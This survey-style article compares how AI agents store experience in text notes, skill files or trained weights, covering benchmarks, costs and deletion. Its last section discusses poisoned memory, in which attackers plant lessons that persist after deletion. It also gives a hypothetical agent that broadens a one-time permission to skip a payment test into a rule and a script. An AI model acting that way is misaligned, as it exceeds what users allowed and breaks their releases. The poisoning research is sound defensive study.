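Rewriting existing lessons did the most harm, while deleting bad ones helped. Earlier lessons also misled the model when it wrote new ones. Even lessons that avoided both problems were less useful than the records they came from, so the model lost some information when it first summarized them.

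Raw records also did well on the household tasks in ALFWorld. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6 percent of the time without memory, 91.1 percent with raw records and 57.1 to 75.3 percent with three published systems that write lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, raw records did worse than one of the lesson systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68 percent without memory, 66 percent with all the raw records and 74 percent with that system.

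Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory files. On 50 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 percent with it, and fell to 68 percent after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48 percent, so its memory still helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18 percent, 10 points below its score without memory. Padding the context to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so context length did not cause the declines.

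Rewriting less often helped. GPT-5.4 solved 59.0 percent of the new puzzles when it rewrote its lessons after every 32 examples, and 43.2 percent when it rewrote them after each one. Letting the model decide when to rewrite was less reliable. Over ten runs, it did better than compulsory rewriting when examples came one at a time, but worse when they came eight at a time.

Keeping every record has a limit too, because 400 puzzles with their solutions take up about 250,000 tokens. Once the records no longer fit in the context, the agent has to search them and may miss the right one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the records as evidence and writing lessons only occasionally. A developer can then check a doubtful lesson against the original record, or discard the lesson and write a new one.

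## Is skill better kept in weights or in written instructions?

Psychologists distinguish between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. An agent can record where the orders database is in one sentence, but how to trace a failed build is harder to write down, because the agent has to decide which log to open, which warnings to ignore and when to give up on a wrong idea. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), draws on a theory that experts differ from novices less in the facts they know than in the actions they perform automatically when a situation calls for them.

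Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts: a test for when it applies, a policy that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far, a test for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. Most of this is easy to put in a skill file. For example, the tracing skill applies when a build reports a missing component, and it ends when the agent has found the two conflicting libraries. The policy is harder to write down because no file can cover every situation, and the agent relies on its weights for the rest. A skill file therefore works well if the weights already hold most of what the file leaves out.

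### The case for weights

Xu and colleagues, who compare stored text to a diary, also give a formal argument for training. They argue that for tasks that combine familiar things in new ways, a model with fixed weights can need far more stored examples than a trained model needs training examples.

Suppose a field has k basic concepts, such as the libraries a program can use, and the agent has to know what happens when any two of them meet. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The store holds worked examples of n pairs, which the agent always gets right. On the other pairs, its accuracy is at most a, even with examples in its context. Its overall accuracy is then at most:

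n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy t that is higher than a, the store needs at least this many examples:

n ≥ N × (t − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 libraries there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 60 percent and the target is 90 percent, the store has to cover three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700. If a is 85 percent, it has to cover a third, or 1,650. The number of examples needed to train a suitable model depends instead on d, a measure of how complex the rule behind the pairs could be. The ratio of stored pairs to training examples grows at least as fast as k²/d, so training gains an advantage in large fields with simple rules.

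The theorem applies only if a is below the target. As Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover a model that already gets 90 percent of new pairs right after reading a few examples. They expect the condition to hold mainly in specialized fields that the original training covered poorly, such as one company's legal conventions. A skill file can also raise a by stating the rule. If the file includes the rule that two libraries conflict whenever they need different versions of a third, the agent may not need any stored pairs.

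The theorem also assumes a learner suited to the rule, and fine-tuning a language model may not provide one. Lampinen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model almost always failed to reverse the facts it had learned, although it could reverse them when they were in its context. The studies that Xu and colleagues cite have conflicting results. In one, agents that trained on their reflections about past tasks did better than agents that stored them as text, and their lead was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In another, which used the same models and data for both methods, fine-tuning and examples in context generalized about equally well.

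Xu and colleagues support their view with research on human experts. Physics novices sort problems by surface features, such as whether they involve an inclined plane, while experts sort them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy. Becoming an expert in this sense requires changes to the connections between brain cells, so Xu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps accumulating notes as a well-organized novice. But a language model has already learned many general principles in its original training, and may only need a note on which one applies. Further training may not reorganize its knowledge either. One study they cite found that 90 percent of the weight changes in ordinary fine-tuning added nothing to the model's knowledge.

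Another argument for weights concerns learning over very long periods. Over thousands of years, people invented new fields and then further fields that built on them. An AI that did the same without human help would come to depend on ideas that were absent from its training. If its weights were fixed, it would have to take in all of this material through its context, and language models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training. The AI would therefore need to have its weights updated repeatedly, until most of what it had trained on was its own work.

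It is unclear how soon this difficulty begins. In the tests of Cartridges, a model could translate Kalamang with a textbook, but a new science is much more to learn than one textbook. The argument also does not show that an agent needs new weights to learn one company's software over a few months.

No experiment has settled this question. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing resources, but they propose a test. An agent would work in one field for many sessions, meeting each concept separately, and then face tasks that combine the concepts. Four versions of the agent would be tested, one with stored cases, one with written rules, one with trained weights, and one with a mixture. If a version with fixed weights consistently matched a trained one, they would consider their claim about performance false for that field.

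### The case for text

Letta argues that an agent can learn more from feedback in words than from the single score that reinforcement learning usually provides. A user's explanation of what went wrong can go straight into the agent's notes. If the change makes the agent worse, a developer can restore the previous text. Prompt optimization, which automatically searches for instructions that improve a model's results, already does something similar for single tasks.

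Letta also accepts that piling up records is a poor way to learn, and wants agents to reorganize their notes between sessions. This is risky because GPT-5.4's lessons about puzzles got worse when the model kept rewriting them. Letta expects developers to eventually train some of this text into weights too, mainly for efficiency.

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the stronger claim that good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that always stay in its context, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's invented example, an agent has a context window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for the current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day. It can work for 50 days before the notes fill the other half. By then a new model may be available to take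 over and compress the notes.

The essay argues that current notes give weak results because good notes are hard to write. A model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and how that copy would respond to a note. The essay proposes training this ability by giving the notes to fresh copies, rewarding the model for how well they do on similar and different tasks, and penalizing long notes. It does not test this proposal, but Engram's experiments support part of it, since training improved how well models used notes.

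*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that real gains in intelligence come only with the next trained model. Both sides therefore rely on new weights, but they differ over who trains them and how often. If developers released a new model every hour, trained on the last hour's lessons, the difference would nearly disappear. But a model trained for everyone does not learn what one company's agent has found out, so the agent has to keep that knowledge in its notes, and any part of a skill that nobody manages to write down is lost when the session ends.

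### Fast learning in text, slow learning in weights

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Dorovatas and colleagues propose using both. Their design has a core model with general abilities, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory. While the agent works, it saves experience to the long-term memory and retrieves it when needed. Occasionally, when the agent is idle and has gathered enough experience, the system trains the core model on it. This training is meant to improve general abilities, while the long-term memory continues to store individual events.

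Dorovatas and colleagues argue against relying on either method alone. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and a model with fixed weights cannot adapt if its work changes fundamentally. Constant training also takes a lot of computation, needs careful settings for every update, and gives the model more chances to forget than rare updates do.

Their paper describes a design but does not test it. It recommends storing compressed experience instead of full records, but an agent that does this may lose information that later training needs. In the puzzle experiments, even well-made lessons were less useful than the records they came from.

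### How much do written skills help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how skill files affect agents' performance on 87 realistic tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and the agent software around it. Each combination attempted every task three times with skill files and three times without, and a program checked the results. People with experience in each field supplied the files, which had to cover a whole class of problems without giving the answer to any one of them. The task instructions did not mention the files, so the agent had to decide whether to open them.

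The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points. Jiang and colleagues report a similar gain of 16.2 points from an earlier version of the benchmark. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 achieved the highest pass rate with the files, 67.3 percent, compared with 51.5 percent without them.

Most users would probably see a smaller gain. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and their files were unusually good, averaging 10.1 on their 12-point scale compared with 6.2 for publicly available ones. Each task also came with only its own files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made 84 of these tasks more realistic, and pass rates dropped substantially when agents had to choose which files to load or find them in a collection of 34,000.

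Written skills helped most where the models probably had the least training. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. This fits the idea that written skills supply the part of a policy that the weights lack.

Pass rates rose by about 20 points on tasks with short or standard-length skill files and by 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. The tasks differed too, so length may not be the only cause of the gap. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the pass rate. Some prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen by itself. Li and colleagues recommend that a skill file state when its method does not apply and offer a simpler alternative.

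They also had three of the combinations write their own files. One session inspected the task and wrote the instructions, and a fresh session then used them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any files. In the earlier version, the loss was only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues found that the second session often overlooked the files, that writing them could interfere with the later work, and that some contained confidently stated mistakes.

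This result provides little evidence about learning from experience, because the first session was told not to solve the task. It had to write down a skill it had not practiced, with no attempts or scores to learn from.

### Lessons from an agent's own work

Agents can write useful instructions after trying a task and seeing the result. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, tested this at IBM with AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated apps. A model attempted practice tasks, and the benchmark reported whether it had passed. The same model then wrote one to three short lessons about each attempt. It merged two lessons only if following one meant following the other, and the software recorded how many lessons went into each resulting guideline. The model then attempted 168 new tasks with its guidelines in the context.

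The table shows the percentage of new tasks that each model completed.

| Model | No guidelines | All of its guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 199 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 completed more tasks when it had more guidelines: 82.7 percent with 12, 85.7 percent with 47 and 89.3 percent with all 191. The set of 12 was the kind of summary a person might ask for, but it lost most of the benefit. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson each, so much of the useful skill was advice for particular situations.

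The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with fewer guidelines. It completed 55.4 percent of the tasks with about 29, some of them chosen for the task at hand, compared with 51.2 percent with all 199. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The difference for gpt-oss-120b is seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat anything below about five as noise. The smaller set was also more relevant to each task, so its size may not explain the whole improvement. Each model wrote its own guidelines, so the weaker model may have had worse ones. A model's starting score also doesn't predict how well it uses a full set, since Gemma-4-31B started far ahead of gpt-oss-120b but gained much less.

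Written guidelines raised scores on the hardest tasks without any change to the models' weights, from 66.7 to 77.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 19.1 to 31.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b. But when gpt-oss-120b had to solve every variant of a hard task, it succeeded only 9.5 percent of the time, up from 4.8 percent. Jayaram and colleagues expect guidelines to turn near misses into successes, but not to help with tasks a model cannot do at all.

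Practice doesn't guarantee correct lessons either. Many attempts produced the same advice for reading long lists through an app's interface, which was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the interface returned 5 items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. The researchers replaced this advice with an instruction to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 percent.

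### Training general skills into the model

A skill file helps only if the agent opens it. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, examined 3.35 million records of real agent use and found that an agent successfully loaded a skill and then took another action in only 3.2 percent of them. They see this as a sign that agents use skills too little. But some of the other tasks may not have needed a skill, so the figure does not measure how many chances the agents missed.

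Liu and colleagues train general skills, such as systematic debugging or code review, into the weights. They leave task-specific skills in files, because these contain details such as how to use a company's private software. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how general each skill was and how well the agent had done. The researchers took records in which the agent had used a general skill and done well. They deleted the agent's request for the skill, the skill's text and later references to it, but kept the actions that followed. They then fine-tuned models to imitate the edited records, so the models learned to act as if they had read the instructions.

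To test general skills, the researchers took 348 tasks and cut off each record just before the agent loaded a skill. The model continued for up to three rounds without the skill's text, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the result from 1 to 5. A second test, with 228 tasks, checked whether the model still tried to load a task-specific skill when it needed one.

| Model and training | Change in quality without the general skill's text | Tried to load a skill when it needed a task-specific one |
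|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | – | 50.0% |
| Edited records only | +54.4% | 13.2% |
| Edited records plus some unedited ones | +42.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, original | – | 65.4% |
| Edited records only | +16.0% | 7.0% |
| Edited records plus some unedited ones | +7.3% | 65.8% |

Models trained only on edited records did best without the general skills, but they almost stopped loading task-specific ones. Adding one unedited record for every four edited ones made the models load task-specific skills again but reduced the gain. Using twice as many edited records and no unedited ones raised the larger model's gain to 24.8 percent.

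Removing the skill text from the training records seems to matter. Training on the same records with the text left in raised quality by only 16.4 percent in the smaller model and lowered it by 11.7 percent in the larger one. Models trained this way often tried to load the missing skill, which used up one of their three rounds, so the test may exaggerate the effect of removing the text.

The smaller model improved about as much on skills absent from its training data as on the others, so part of the gain may come from better general working habits. Liu and colleagues did not test the original models with the skill text in context, so their results show that training is better than working without the skill, but not that it is better than reading the skill file.

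### Withdrawing the instructions during training

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, compared trained skills with skills in the context. They use reinforcement learning and gradually take the skill files away. For the household tasks in ALFWorld, the model starts with six files. Every ten training steps, the software tests the model on practice tasks that match each file:

helpfulness = success rate with skill files − success rate without them

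It keeps only files with a positive score, and the maximum number falls from six to three to none. Early in training the files helped little, because the model had not yet learned to follow them. They then became more useful, and finally less useful as the model learned to work without them.

The table compares this method with AgentOCR, which uses similar training without skill files, and SkillRL, which keeps the files in the context during use. It shows the percentage of household tasks completed and search questions answered correctly by Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion weights.

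| Method | Skill files during use | Household tasks, 3B | Household tasks, 7B | Search questions, 3B | Search questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOCR | No | 78.2 | 81.2 | 34.2 | 40.1 |
| SkillRL | Yes | 82.4 | 89.9 | 38.9 | 47.1 |
| SKILL0 | No | 87.9 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 44.4 |

SKILL0 beat SkillRL in the smaller model, but Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL on that model without its initial training stage or its updates to the skill files. In the larger model, they tied on household tasks and SkillRL did better on search questions. Trained skills can therefore match written ones on familiar kinds of task, but SKILL0 doesn't consistently do better. Because SkillRL also trains the model, this comparison mainly shows whether a trained agent still needs written skills.

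In the smaller model, the gain over AgentOCR on search questions also comes mostly from one of the seven question sets. Accuracy on that set rose from 24.0 to 63.7 percent, while the average over the other six rose by one point.

How the files are removed makes a large difference. When a model had all six files throughout training and then lost them, its success on household tasks fell by 12.3 points. When the files were removed gradually, the model did 1.6 points better without them than with them. A model that always has instructions during training can come to depend on them, much as Liu and colleagues' models kept trying to load a missing skill. *SKILLC* (2026) runs paired attempts with and without the skill and gives the model more credit for succeeding without it, whereas SKILL0 uses the comparison only to decide which files to keep.

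### Which skills suit which place?

General skills are the best candidates for training. A method for finding conflicts between libraries applies to many programs, so examples from one program can help the agent with another. The online shop's release checklist is of little use for other work, and it depends on names and settings that the agent has to get exactly right, so it belongs in a file. The agent still has to keep the habit of opening that file.

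Frequent use also favors weights, because a skill stored there is available on every task, even if the agent doesn't think to look for a file. A rarely used skill provides few successful records to train on, and later training may overwrite it before the agent needs it again. But developers have the most reason to train common skills into new models themselves, which makes it less worthwhile for each user to train them separately. This may also be why skill files helped least in software engineering and mathematics.

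Written instructions suit skills that change quickly. Correcting the advice about page limits took one new sentence, whereas a model trained on that advice would have needed new examples and another round of tests. Many skills have both a stable part and a part that changes. For example, the coding agent could learn to read build logs through training and look up the current versions of the shop's libraries in a file.

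The choice also depends on how strong the model is. DeepSeek-V3.2 could use 191 guidelines at once, so its developers have less reason to train them into the weights. A model that works better with 29 needs either a good way to select among them or training that makes some of them unnecessary.

A skill can also start as a written file and move into the weights later. The file is easy to correct while the agent tests whether the skill works, and each success adds a record for later training. Once the skill is stable and in regular use, developers can train it into the weights and compare the agent's results with and without the file, as SKILL0 and ENGRAM's gates do. They should keep the file even if the agent no longer needs it, because the training won't carry over to the next model.

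## What does each choice cost?

Experience stored as text costs the most money when the model reads it, and experience stored in weights costs the most during training, so the cheaper choice depends on how often the agent uses what it has learned.

### The break-even number of queries

Let W be the one-time cost of writing a memory and R the cost of the reading needed to answer one query. After N queries the memory has cost W + N × R in total. Weights and text have cost the same when:

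N = (W_weights − W_text) / (R_text − R_weights)

The numerator is the extra cost of writing to weights, and the denominator is the saving on each query. Beyond N queries, storing experience in weights is cheaper.

Fang and colleagues published token counts for their HaluMem experiment, which used 4,428 questions, counting repeats in later sessions. In the table, "writing" covers everything the model read and produced while extracting facts, updating the store or preparing training questions, but not the training itself. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips that run the model.

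| Method | Tokens for writing | Tokens read per question | GPU-hours to answer all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue in context | 0 | 242,000 | 23.4 |
| Extracted history in context | 42 million | 233,000 | 22.5 |
| Retrieval | 63 million | 384 | 0.9 |
| Self-distilled adapter | 150 million | 74 | 1.0 |
| Adapter checked against text | 171 million | 294 | 1.8 |

The adapter takes 150 million more tokens to write than raw dialogue kept in the context, but it saves about 240,000 tokens per query, so it breaks even after about 600 queries.

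The adapter takes much longer to break even against retrieval, which reads only about 310 more tokens per query. Fang and colleagues put the adapter's extra writing at 57 million tokens, so it breaks even after about 180,000 queries. The 57 million counts only the tokens the model read, whereas the 150 million also includes the tokens it produced. Counting both raises the extra writing to 87 million tokens and the break-even point to about 280,000 queries.

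The adapter took 1.0 GPU-hours to answer all the questions and retrieval took 0.9, so the adapter saved no computing time over retrieval. The few hundred extra tokens that retrieval adds probably take a chip very little time to process. A developer who pays for computing time might therefore never recover the cost of writing to weights if the alternative is retrieval. The adapter did save about 18 seconds of GPU time per question compared with raw dialogue.

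The adapter checked against text takes the most compute to write and reads nearly as much text as retrieval does, so developers would choose it only for its accuracy.

### One user or eight?

The 600 queries that Fang and colleagues give "per stored memory" probably apply to all eight users' memories combined. The reading totals cover all eight users, and the writing totals probably do too, although they do not say so. Each history is about a million tokens long, and extracting the facts took 30 million input tokens. The model would have read the whole history about thirty times if that total were for one user, but fewer than four times each if it were for eight, which repeated instructions and earlier notes could explain.

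If the totals cover eight users, one user's memory takes about 19 million tokens to write. That memory breaks even after about 78 queries against raw dialogue and about 23,000 against retrieval, or 35,000 counting the tokens the model produced.

The system writes after every session, and users in the long version of *HaluMem* have about 121 sessions on average. Over that many sessions, the adapter uses fewer tokens than raw dialogue if the user asks more than about 78 questions, or roughly two every three sessions. It uses fewer than retrieval only if the user asks more than about 23,000, or 190 per session. A coding agent that looks things up a thousand times a day would reach 23,000 queries in just over three weeks, while an agent that looks things up twice a year would take 39 years to reach 78.

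### When repeated context is cheaper

Prompt caching lets providers reuse the KV cache for text that a model has processed recently, so they often charge less for that text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8, $40 and $0.20 respectively. Reading cached input costs 5 percent of the normal input price on Opus 5.5 and 2.5 percent on Fable 5.2.

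The table applies these prices to one user's share of the HaluMem token counts. The example is hypothetical because the adapters belonged to a much smaller Qwen model. It excludes the cost of training and of generating the answers.

| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one user's memory for an adapter | $162 | $324 |
| Reading the raw dialogue once, normal price | $0.97 | $1.93 |
| Reading the raw dialogue once, cached price | $0.05 | $0.05 |
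| Break-even queries at the normal price | about 170 | about 170 |
| Break-even queries at the cached price | about 3,350 | about 6,700 |

Even at the normal price, the break-even point is higher than 78 queries, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and preparing training questions takes a lot of output. The cached price then raises it 20-fold on Opus 5.5 and 40-fold on Fable 5.2. A developer can offset part of this increase by preparing the training data in batches that don't need an immediate answer, for which Anthropic charges half price. On Opus 5.5, that would lower the break-even point at the cached price to about 1,700 queries.

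The discount applies only if the next query comes soon enough. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes or an hour, and charges 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price to write it to the cache. Someone who asks fifty questions in an hour gets the discount on nearly all of them, but someone who asks one a day never gets it. Frequent use should make storing experience in weights worthwhile, but it also makes long contexts cheaper. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) adds that caches do not last from one session to the next, because servers need the space for other work.

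These prices also change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of reusing processed text by 75 percent when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. A break-even point calculated in August would then have been about four times too low. The comparison with retrieval changes much less, because retrieved passages are short and differ between queries.

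### What the published counts leave out

The largest omission is the training itself. After each session, Fang and colleagues ran 30 rounds of training with 60 questions each, so the student model generated 1,800 practice answers. That comes to about 218,000 answers over an average user's history, although the benchmark has only about 550 questions per user.

The teacher also had to process each practice answer with up to 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens) of memory in its context. If the software reprocessed that memory for every answer, one user's teacher would read up to about 650 million tokens, around 35 times the amount of writing included in the published totals. The break-even point against raw dialogue would then rise from 78 queries to about 2,800. The software could avoid much of this repeated processing by caching the memory, which stays the same throughout a session's training.

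Developers also pay for training runs that fail. Fang and colleagues trained a second model to ask the questions the student answered worst. In an early test, the student scored 26 percent, compared with 61 percent when it trained on ordinary questions. They also fine-tuned all the model's weights, which cost far more than training an adapter and did no better. A developer who copies a published method can avoid some of these failures, but may have to search for good settings again for a different model or kind of work.

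Testing each new version before release adds to the cost. If the version fails, the developer has paid for both the training and the tests without getting a usable model.

Adapters don't carry over to a new model, so developers have to pay to build them again. CLAM builds an adapter in about ten seconds, but it needs a hypernetwork that Suri and Manocha train separately for each base model. New models come out often. Fable 5.2, for example, followed Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. Someone who used an adapter for that long would have to make about 330 queries a day to reach 23,000.

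Text notes carry over to a new model, but it may not use them as well as the old one did. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems, with different models answering questions from the same stores. For many of the systems, changing the answering model affected accuracy more than it did with plain retrieval from the original history.

Storing experience also takes time. Omri and colleagues point out that when sessions arrive faster than a system can write them to memory, either the user waits or the agent answers from an out-of-date memory. They studied text stores, but the same problem arises while an adapter is still training.

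### What does a text store cost to build?

Writing text to memory takes little time and compute only if the system saves it mostly unchanged. Many memory systems first have a language model extract, rewrite or link the facts. Using Qwen3-4B on LoCoMo conversations, Suri and Manocha found that Mem0 took about 200 seconds and 49 model calls to build a memory of one conversation. A-Mem, another text system, took 26 minutes.

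*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared a Mem0 store with giving the model the whole conversation, using 500 LongMemEval conversations that averaged 101,600 tokens. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracted the facts for the store, and GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

| | Mem0 store | Whole conversation in context |
|---|---|---|
| Building the memory | 4.35 cents | 0 |
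| First question | 0.13 cents | 2.65 cents |
| Each later question | 0.13 cents | 0.36 cents, with a 90 percent caching discount |
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 82.4% |

The store became cheaper than using the whole conversation at about the tenth question. Without the caching discount, it would have been cheaper from the second. After 20 questions it had cost 26 percent less in total, but it was wrong so often that each correct answer cost more, about 0.71 cents compared with 0.57 cents for the whole conversation. The extracted facts left out details and missed changes. For example, one user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still supplied the old number.

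Retrieval itself was probably not the main problem. He and colleagues tested plain retrieval from the unprocessed history on the same benchmark. With Qwen3.6-27B and up to two rounds of searching, it answered 81.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for the whole history in context and 79.4 percent for the best of the eleven memory systems. Using a model to reorganize the history therefore did not improve accuracy here. It sometimes helped on their other two benchmarks, which rely less on finding one stated fact. On the harder of these, however, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 39.7 percent with the whole history and 34.5 percent with retrieval.

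### Which uses favor which place?

Putting a short history straight into the context is cheapest if the agent needs it only a few times, because there is no writing cost to recover. With the discount, this is also true for many questions asked in quick succession. For a long history that a user returns to now and then, retrieval from the original records is usually cheaper than either alternative, because it needs little preparation and reads a few hundred or a few thousand tokens per query.

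Cost alone will seldom justify training on one person's private experience, because few people ask an agent 23,000 questions about their own history before the model changes. A developer who gives every user an adapter must also store and serve thousands of them. Shared experience spreads the cost of training over many users. A thousand people using the same memory would reach 23,000 queries after 23 questions each. Fang and colleagues accordingly recommend weights for knowledge that many users need, such as a common workflow or the right way to call a tool.

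Text suits facts that change, because storing them in weights means retraining the adapter after each change. It takes about 190 queries to make up for each session's writing, not counting the training, so a fact that changes every week is worth storing in weights only if it is used heavily.

Training can become worthwhile sooner for skills than for facts, because an agent's software resends the context at every step of a task. He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the records of two similar past tasks before each household task in ALFWorld. The success rate rose from 52.2 to 73.1 percent, and the agent needed about 23 steps instead of 32. But token use per task rose from 76,000 to about 235,000, including a share of the tokens used to collect the records. If training could teach the same skill without the records, it would save far more per task than the 310 tokens an adapter saves on a factual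 question.

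## How can wrong or poisoned experience be taken back?

Suppose a payment provider's test server is temporarily down, and the user tells the coding agent to release a new version of the online shop without running the payment test. The agent writes down a broader lesson, that the payment test is unreliable and may be skipped. Over the next few weeks, it copies the lesson into a summary of the team's release process and a release skill file, and writes a script that leaves the test out. Developers then train the model on the agent's successful releases, several of which skipped the test.

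Retracting a lesson means removing it and its effects on later behavior. Deleting the original note is easy, but that doesn't change any summary, skill file, script or weights based on it. The same problem arises when an attacker plants the lesson in something the agent reads, which researchers call poisoning. Xu and colleagues point out that if an agent automatically saves what it reads, an attack on one session can affect later ones too.

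### From a stored lesson to a response

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) follows such a lesson through five stages. The survey draws on 683 papers about agents that update their own memory, tools or weights, and about related systems. The table applies the five stages to the payment test.

| Stage | Meaning | The false lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Where the influence is stored | The note, and later the skill file, the script and the weights |
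| Adaptation | The operation that changes it | The agent turns permission for one afternoon into a general rule |
| Violation | The safety property that fails | The rule applies more widely than the user allowed |
| Exposure | Where the failure becomes visible | Customers can't pay after a release, and no test caught the fault |
| Response | What people or software do about it | They stop the release, correct the note, and repair whatever came from it |

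The user's permission was legitimate, and the harm came from reusing it too broadly. The failure may also appear long after the change that caused it. A developer who sees only the broken checkout page might retrain the model when the fault is in a note.

An agent's memory can be unsound even when it causes no visible harm. Chen and colleagues cite SkillMisevo-Bench, a benchmark that tested 21 setups of agents that write their own skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills and 19 later retrieved them, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. The other six still had unsafe skills that they might use in a later task.

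Stopping a bad release, correcting the note behind it and repairing everything derived from that note are separate tasks. Chen and colleagues found that most research deals with what an agent may store, retrieve and act on, or with containing a failure as it happens. There is little evidence that anyone can repair the derived items, and there are few tests of whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. Recovery is also harder to prove than an attack, which only has to succeed once, because it has to cover every place from which the lesson could return. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and also found more on accumulating and retrieving experience than on recovering from it or giving it up.

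### Deleting a note from a store

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information remains after deletion in *AfterDeleteBench*. They put an invented secret into an agent's memory, had the software build a summary from the stored messages, deleted the original message, and then asked for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reproduced it exactly in 68 percent of 200 cases. In matched runs where the memory had never contained the secret, the model never produced it.

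The summary in this test copied the messages, so it still contained the secret word for word. In another test, the memory held only the three parts of each secret, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Three models still reconstructed the exact secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

Skills derived from poisoned experience can last in the same way. In *SkillJack* (2026), they affected an agent's behavior in 10 of 25 tasks, and still affected 8 after the researchers deleted the records the skills came from.

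An agent may also be able to work out deleted information from the records that remain. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets and spread clues to them through long conversations. They deleted the messages that stated a secret, then tested whether a model could recover it using the memory system's own search, and whether the same model could recover it when given all the surviving records related to it. The table shows how often four models recovered the secret from a store of individual messages.

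| What the researchers deleted | Through the system's own search | From all surviving related records |
|---|---|---|
| The messages that stated the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those messages and the ten that the search ranked highest | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Those messages and ten that a language model chose from the search's top 20 | 8–11% | 41–46% |

A system that can no longer answer may therefore still hold the evidence. Deleting five or fewer well-chosen clues would have been enough for each secret, but the search often failed to find the right ones. In a smaller test, widening the search helped more than deleting all 20 original candidates.

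The coding agent could have a similar problem with false lessons, although they differ from secrets. If its store still holds ten records of releases that went well without the payment test, it may draw the same conclusion again.

Complete deletion can work when all the knowledge is in text. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a simulated world and kept notes in files. The researchers erased from one agent's files every mention of a technique for making extra building blocks. That agent then built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. The researchers knew which technique to look for, but a developer may not know everything that a false lesson has influenced.

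### Tracing what came from a note

Provenance, the record of where each stored item came from, lets software find derived items that no longer resemble their source. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, built a system called DeLLM that records which earlier messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply. If a user deletes message m, the system also deletes every reply written with m in the context, every reply written with one of those replies in the context, and so on:

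Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

For the coding agent, the same method would lead from the note to the summary, then to the skill file, and then to the script, even though the script never mentions the payment test.

Ohrimenko tested two small OpenAI models on facts about 100 invented people. Before deletion, the models answered every question. When the user only asked them to forget a fact, they still stated it 96 to 98.5 percent of the time. With DeLLM, they stated it 2.5 percent of the time, close to the 1 to 1.7 percent for models with no memory, and still answered every question about the other facts. Deleting messages by similarity of meaning was much less precise. On a subset of the people, this method had to remove so many messages to match DeLLM's deletion rate that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8 percent.

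This precision depends on a small context. If the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, deleting the first message means deleting everything after it. DeLLM therefore retrieves at most five relevant messages for each reply. On one set of conversations, this lowered accuracy from 84 to 79 percent for one model and from 76 to 69 percent for the other.

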